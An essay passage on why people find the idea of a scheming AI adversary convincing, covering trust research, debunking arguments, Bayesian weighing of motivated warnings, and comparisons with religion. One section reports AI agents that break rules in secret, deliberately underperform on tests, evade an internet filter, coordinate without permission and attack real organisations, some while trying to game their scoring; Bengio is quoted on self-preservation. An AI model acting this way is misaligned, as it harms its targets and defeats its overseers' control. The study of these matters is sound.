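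People's dislike of human-made hazards may depend on comparing them directly with natural ones. When people rate hazards separately, they dread almost every natural hazard more than any technology, including nuclear power. *Perceptions of ecological risk from natural hazards* (Axelrod, McDaniels and Slovic, 1999) surveyed 68 people, who thought that natural and technological hazards posed a similar, moderate risk to the environment on average.

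Research on trust is closer to the case of a scheming AI, because a system that behaves well until it can do as it likes betrays the people who relied on it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether people mind a loss more when a person causes it than when chance does. Players chose between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. In one version, a second player decided the outcome, and earned $22 if the first player got $8 but only $15 if the first player got $15. In another, a marble drawn from an urn decided, and the second player received the same amounts but had no say.

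Each gambler stated the lowest probability of a good outcome at which they would take the risk. Someone who cared only about average winnings would answer (10 − 8) ÷ (15 − 8), or about 0.29. The average answer was 0.32 when the urn decided and 0.54 when a person decided. Someone indifferent to risk would show this gap if being cheated felt about $3.50 worse than losing the same money to the marbles. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) later found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people in six countries, including Brazil, China and Turkey, were also less willing to take risks when the uncertainty came from another person.

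Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), however, found no sign of betrayal aversion in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* In two studies with 841 participants, they made sure that people thought their chances of winning were the same with a stranger as in a lottery. People risked their money more readily on the stranger than on the lottery. They think people feel uneasy about showing distrust, which may not apply to a machine. Their sample was much larger than the 60 decision makers in the comparison above, so it is doubtful that people generally resent betrayal more than bad luck.

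Compensatory control theory could still be right even if people would rather be harmed by chance than by betrayal, because a person may hate being betrayed and still find betrayal easier to understand than bad luck. But the theory explains an enemy's appeal by the relief it brings, so it needs evidence of that relief. There is none for a scheming AI, and the closest evidence, on choices between equal harms, suggests that people prefer a chance harm, such as a lightning strike, to a betrayal.

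### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

People may also find the AI adversary convincing because AI systems have started to do some of the things in the story. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported experiments in which leading models sometimes secretly broke rules or deliberately did badly on a test. The researchers designed the experiments to elicit this behaviour. The models also sometimes recognised that they were being tested, so it is hard to say how they would behave otherwise.

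In 2026, AI systems attacked real targets. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test scored them.

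Other cases followed. On 30 July, Anthropic said its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly, Anadolu Agency reported. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got round a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. Reuters reported at the end of that month that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

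These incidents don't establish whether any system was scheming. Agents that attack a company to understand a scoring system look more like Carlsmith's reward seeker than his schemer. The incidents show that capable systems can ignore limits and coordinate without permission, which the AI adversary scenario also requires, but not what goals the systems would pursue if they had more power.

The same events can support a structural account. Hugging Face faced hundreds of agents acting together, with no single mastermind. Companies were testing powerful hacking skills while competing with one another, and people had misconfigured some of the tests. The psychological explanations in this section might account for why a reader would remember only the swarm of agents, even though the events were real.

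If people believe in an AI adversary because of evidence, that belief should rise after such incidents, and most among those who follow the news closely, whether or not they feel in control of their lives. It should also change with the details. For example, someone who reads METR's finding about the scoring system should become less sure that the agents had a hidden agenda. Polls have not yet tested these predictions.

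Recent evidence can't fully explain the scenario's appeal, because the scenario was popular before any of that evidence existed. *Terminator* came out in 1984 and Bostrom's book in 2014. Bostrom's arguments could have convinced readers who had never seen an AI system misbehave, but most of the film's audience had no such arguments to go on.

| Explanation | Would a control threat increase belief in an AI adversary in particular? | What should increase it most | Would the belief bring relief? |
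|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory control | Yes | Feeling powerless while distrusting institutions | Yes |
| Seeing minds in machines | Only if it makes people want to understand the machine | Erratic behaviour by the AI system itself | Perhaps, by making the machine seem predictable |
| Agency detection under threat | Only if it also frightens people | Alarming news of any kind | No clear prediction |
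| Blame | No | Many victims and no obvious human culprit | No clear prediction |
| Stories and faces | No | Films and news with a villain | No |
| Dread and novelty | No | A larger, less familiar disaster, with or without an agent | No |
| Research convenience | No | Work on modelling or testing AI systems | No |
| Evidence and arguments | No | Incidents such as the Hugging Face attack | No |

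## Does a psychological motive count against the danger being real?

Suppose researchers ran the missing experiment and found that people who feel powerless believe more readily in a scheming AI. A sceptic could then tell a worried friend that she believes in the danger only because it gives her an enemy. How much this should trouble her depends on how the cause of a belief is related to its truth.

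### Causes and reasons

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had a painful skin disease that is said to cause self-loathing. Some writers have suggested the disease explains his views on alienation. Even if it does, a critic who rejects those views has to find a flaw in the reasons Marx gave for them.

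But the cause of a belief does sometimes matter. If someone chose her opinion by tossing a coin, she should give it up once she remembers doing so, because the coin would have landed the same way whatever the truth was. Kahane calls a process like this "off track". Most such processes are less random than a coin toss. A doting mother, for example, would admire her son whatever he did.

The premises of a debunking argument are that some cause explains a person's belief and that this cause doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. If both premises are true, the person isn't justified in holding the belief.

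Explaining what caused a belief does not by itself count against it. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of his belief that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy. He believes this because he remembers that the baby is called Owen, and that memory is both the cause of his belief and a good reason for it. The accusation in the title works only if "just" is accurate, meaning that nothing else supports the belief and its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true.

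A common way to check whether a motive undermines a belief is to ask whether the person would still hold the belief if it were false. Predictions need some care here, because an AI takeover in 2040 can't cause anyone's belief in 2026. But current evidence that makes a takeover more or less likely, such as how AI systems behave in tests, can influence what people believe now. If the worried friend would be just as worried even if every test had shown obedient systems, the sceptic has a point.

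Even then, he would not have shown that she is wrong, since a belief chosen by coin toss can still be true. Kahane stresses that debunking arguments can show only that someone isn't justified in believing a claim.

### Does the control account meet the condition?

Kahane complains that writers often propose a surprising hypothesis about the source of a belief, treat the hypothesis as established, and then treat the belief as discredited. The control account of AI fears is especially open to this complaint, because large replications have mostly failed to find that threatening people's sense of control changes what they believe, and nobody seems to have tested whether it affects belief in an AI adversary.

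Better evidence might turn up, but the first premise would still be hard to establish. Every belief has some irrelevant causes. Kahane notes that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, which is no objection to relativity. A debunking argument succeeds only if causes unrelated to the truth leave no room for causes that track it. Van Elk and Lodder's corrected average for control threats, r = .186, corresponds to about 3.5 per cent of the variation in people's preference for structure. If the figure for belief in an AI adversary were similar, there would be plenty of room for arguments and evidence. A group statistic can't be used to tell what moved one person, so it is a poor basis for telling a stranger that she believes something only because she feels powerless.

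The motive could also get someone interested in the danger. A woman who has lost her factory job might pick up Bostrom's book because a story about a hidden enemy appeals to her, and then find his arguments convincing. Kahane allows that a belief can be justified if a dubious motive leads someone to look for good reasons and those reasons now sustain it. The case is different if the motive also makes weak reasons look strong to the woman. Other people would find it difficult to tell these cases apart, and perhaps she would too.

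The second premise is easier to accept. If a worker loses his job because the factory's main customer went elsewhere, and the loss leads him to believe that AI systems will deceive their makers, the cause of his belief has no bearing on whether it is true. But some people feel powerless because of what they know about AI. An engineer who has repeatedly warned her managers about a model and been ignored has learned something about how well the company would handle a dangerous system, so her feeling of powerlessness is partly a response to the facts.

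### How much a motive weakens a warning

Most people can't assess the arguments about superintelligence themselves and have to rely on what others tell them. They often reject what they are told by attributing a bias to the speaker, as Ballantyne (2015) observes in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. A simple calculation shows how much a bias should count.

Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real, and an expert then tells you that it is. You judge that she would say this with a probability of 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.2 if it were not. Her warning is therefore four times as likely if the danger is real, a likelihood ratio of 4. Multiplying your initial odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio gives 4 to 9, so you should now think there is about a 31 per cent chance (4/13) that the danger is real.

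You then learn that she has felt powerless for years and takes some comfort in having an enemy. You decide that this makes her more likely to give the warning in either case, and raise the probability to 0.85 if the danger is real and 0.30 if it isn't. The ratio of these probabilities falls to about 2.8 and your estimate to about 24 per cent. The motive matters because it raises the chance of a false alarm by half but barely changes the chance of a correct warning.

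| Expert's motive to warn | Chance she warns if the danger is real | Chance she warns if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Your estimate after her warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 31% |
| Some | 0.85 | 0.30 | 2.8 | 24% |
| Strong | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 12% |
| So strong that she always warns | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any others. As the motive gets stronger, the estimate after a warning falls towards 10 per cent but never below it. A sceptic who argues that the danger is less likely because people want to believe in it would also have to claim that they are more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. A motive could also make a denial slightly more informative. If the expert with some motive to warn says there is no danger, your estimate should fall to about 2.3 per cent, compared with 2.7 per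 cent if she had no such motive.

Warnings from several experts are stronger evidence if the experts reached their opinions separately. Two independent warnings from people with no motive would raise your estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10 to 64 per cent, and two from people with some motive would raise it to 47 per cent. But if the second expert got her opinion from the first, or both got it from the same book, her warning adds little. Many people who worry about superintelligence know each other and have read the same authors, which may be a better reason to discount their agreement than anything about their sense of control.

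A psychological motive affects how much we should trust a person's word, but not the strength of evidence that others can check. If such a laboratory result is three times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't, it triples the odds that the danger is real, whether the scientist who found it is anxious or calm. The same goes for events such as the attack on Hugging Face. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI did not notice what its agents had done until Hugging Face told it, so the company is very unlikely to have imagined the attack because it wanted an enemy. Motives can still influence which experiments people run and how they describe the results, which is a good reason to read how a test was set up before accepting that the model was scheming.

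### Fear of AI as religion, panic or conspiracy theory

Scholars of religion were comparing ideas about AI to prophecy well before ChatGPT. Robert Geraci did so in his 2008 article *Apocalyptic AI*, discussed at length in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student's essay for the effective altruism community. Geraci compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writings. Believers in those traditions felt alienated from the world and expected God to end history, make a new world and give them glorified bodies. In the robotics books, evolution replaces God, and people upload their minds into machines to live in a virtual paradise. Geraci was mainly describing hope, so his comparison applies more directly to people who expect AI to save them than to those who expect it to kill them.

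The anthropologist Beth Singler has written about a more frightening example, Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment posted on the forum LessWrong in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes everyone who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Singler compares it to Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that believing in God is the safer bet. The Basilisk has a plan and an understandable motive, so it ought to be an enemy that makes the world seem orderly. Yet Yudkowsky, who founded the forum, banned discussion of it because he thought it had psychologically harmed some readers.

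More recently, Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, writes that a machine smarter than people at everything is a dream "unmoored from reality", and finds parallels with conspiracy thinking. HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) quotes the anthropologist Jeremy Cohen, who sees "magical thinking" in popular ideas about such machines. According to a book review in Lawfare, the writer Adam Becker (not Ernest Becker) treats the hope that humanity will use AI to turn whole galaxies into resources as part of the same vision as the fear that humanity will become a resource itself.

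An article in New Humanist raised the possibility of a moral panic, in which an elite builds up a "folk devil" and legislators rush through laws that are hard to undo. It suggested that preventing superintelligence has become a sacred value for some campaigners, one they will not weigh against costs. The article warns that frightened governments may skip public debate and judicial review, but it doesn't claim that the danger is imaginary.

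Others do treat the psychology as a refutation. In Just Tech's *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot argues that the prophesied AI apocalypse is no different from earlier ones, and infers that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". This is close to a pure case of the genetic fallacy, because a resemblance between two apocalypse stories is no evidence about what a particular AI system will do.

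Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, called belief in AI doom a religion and a "doomsday cult" in September 2026. According to Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026), he says the prophecies have no basis in technical reality and date from the early 2000s, before today's systems existed. The first is a claim about evidence, and if true it would be a strong objection whether or not the believers resemble a cult. The second has some force as a debunking argument, because people who were already convinced in 2003 can't have been convinced by the behavior of modern AI systems. But an early prediction usually gains credibility if it later begins to come true. And since Palantir sells AI software, anyone who judges claims by motive would have to discount Sankar's too.

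Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the AI industry for imposing the story that AI could destroy humanity. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, thinks elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. He gives the example of Wulfstan, Archbishop of York, who preached in 1014 that the world was nearing its end. Wulfstan was wrong about that, but Viking invaders had just driven his king into exile. A warning can be overblown in the way Robbins describes and still be about a serious danger.

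### What people who fear AI reply

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the most prominent people to warn of catastrophe from AI, told New Humanist that today's models already show early signs of deceiving people and acting to preserve themselves. He answers the charge of panic with evidence and doesn't discuss motive, which he has no need to do if the evidence is good.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* expresses 95 per cent confidence that AI predictions resemble religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility at least somewhat. Its author trusts climate scientists more, partly because their forecasts have done well. In one assessment, all 17 models had correctly projected warming, and 10 had projected roughly the right amount. AI researchers, by contrast, have often promised too much since the 1950s.

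A commenter who had worked on climate change for almost ten years replied that environmentalism also has an apocalyptic streak, which scholars have studied, so it was inconsistent to discount only AI risk. Another pointed out that Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, about a century before anyone detected them, and argued that a good theory can justify a prediction with no precedent. A third listed recent AI forecasts that had been too cautious, such as those about when a computer would beat a champion at Go. The author conceded that these points made AI risk somewhat more credible.

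The track record is a better argument than the resemblance to religion because commenters in the discussion could dispute the record with facts, and the author could change position in response. The author also wrote that AI would deserve priority over climate change if a general AI existed, and even more so if one had almost escaped. Events could test this commitment, although people disagree about whether any current system counts as general.

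One commenter was less defensive and agreed that stories of an AI apocalypse have a strong religious pull, writing that the choice they present between salvation and destruction offers "relief from uncertainty". The commenter added that many young people come to the movement from strict religious backgrounds and may be looking for meaning. This is very close to what compensatory control theory would predict, and the commenter is sympathetic to the movement, but it is one person's impression.

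Another reader described a man who is so afraid of lung cancer that he quits smoking, then dies in a car crash because he wasn't wearing a seatbelt. Cigarettes were still dangerous, but his obsession may have made him neglect the seatbelt. Similarly, if a wish for an enemy distorts how people think about AI, they could be right to worry about a scheming AI and still pay too little attention to dangers that involve no enemy, like gradual disempowerment.

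### Dismissing the danger can be comforting too

Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute can have debunking explanations. People who feel powerless could find order by deciding that the authorities have AI under control, as Shepherd and Kay's work on complicated issues suggests. They could also find it by trusting in scientific progress, as Rutjens's participants did. Sankar offers his audience something like this when he proposes using AI to make America's next 250 years as amazing as the last. Ball's account also supplies an enemy, the AI industry. None of this is a reason to think Sankar or Ball is wrong.

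The same arithmetic applies to reassuring opinions. Suppose the probability that an expert will tell you there is no danger is 0.8 if there is none and 0.2 if there is. Hearing him say so should lower your estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. If he also finds the thought comforting, and this raises the probabilities to 0.85 and 0.30, your estimate should fall only to about 3.8 per cent. Someone who discounts frightening opinions for their psychological appeal but accepts reassuring ones at face value will end up too confident that there is no danger.

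### Real conspiracies and real enemies

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, the philosopher Karl Popper made a related complaint about what he called the conspiracy theory of society, the view that explaining something like a war or a recession means finding the people who wanted it and secretly planned it. He thought this view was a leftover from religion. Homer's readers could attribute the Trojan War to scheming gods, and when people stopped believing in such gods, they gave that role to powerful groups. This resembles Kay and colleagues' idea that one controller can replace another.

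Popper accepted that people conspire, but thought their plans seldom succeed because other people react in ways the planners did not foresee. In his view, most of what happens in a society is unintended. For instance, someone who urgently wants to buy a house does not want to raise prices, but raises them a little by entering the market. Popper thought social scientists should mainly study such effects, so he would probably have found structural AI risk the more promising subject.

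Charles Pigden, a philosopher at the University of Otago, replied in 1995 that hardly anyone holds the view Popper attacked, that every event is the result of a successful plot. Refuting that view does not refute theories about particular plots. Real plots are common in history. Coups, for example, have to be planned in secret. Each conspiracy theory therefore has to be judged on the evidence for it.

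Pigden's reply is a reason not to dismiss the AI adversary scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario likely. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about one possible future plot, while the theory Popper had in mind is much closer to suspecting a hidden AI behind every power cut and market crash. Popper's reason for expecting plots to fail also applies less well to a superintelligence, which would be better than people at foreseeing how others will react. Its predictions might still be wrong in a world full of other AI systems.

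The experiments on enemies support a similar distinction between inventing an enemy and exaggerating one. Obama, McCain and Al-Qaeda all existed, but participants may have exaggerated their influence. If the same bias affects beliefs about AI, we should expect people to attribute too much of the total danger to an AI adversary. The comparison is imperfect because Al-Qaeda had already carried out attacks, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. With AI, people therefore have to judge both whether such an enemy will exist and how much it could do.

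### How to check your own judgement

The most direct check is to take evidence that worried you and describe it again without a plotter. The attack on Hugging Face, for instance, can be described as agents joining forces or as a company losing track of them. If the first description frightens you and the second bores you, part of your reaction is to the enemy. This doesn't tell you which reaction to correct, and the second description may deserve more worry than you give it.

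Levy's *Dreaming of the End of the World* suggests two signs that someone enjoys a prediction of doom without really believing it. One is that weak evidence is enough for them. People who think aliens built the pyramids, for example, often argue only that they can't see how else it was done. A screenshot of a chatbot's message about wanting freedom is weak evidence of danger from AI, because a chatbot can produce such a message for many reasons. An independent investigation of what a system did is stronger evidence. If the screenshot moved you more, its appeal probably had little to do with its value as evidence.

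Levy's other sign is that the belief changes nothing in the person's life. An Ipsos poll in May 2012 found that one in seven people worldwide thought the end was near, but few of them seem to have taken out loans in the expectation of never having to repay them. Levy thought climate scientists were different, because their evidence had survived hostile scrutiny and some had decided not to have children, but that it was probably too soon to say the same of AI experts. The test is less reliable for ordinary readers, because someone who sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe still has good reason to keep paying into a pension.

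Compensatory control theory suggests looking at when your opinion of the danger changes. You could write down your estimate once a month, with a note of what has happened since the last one. It makes sense for the estimate to rise after new findings about AI, but if it rises after a bad month at work or an illness in the family, with no news about AI, your circumstances are probably affecting it.

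People who think the danger is nonsense can keep the same diary. They can also write down in advance which result or incident would change their minds, so that it is harder to explain away if it happens.
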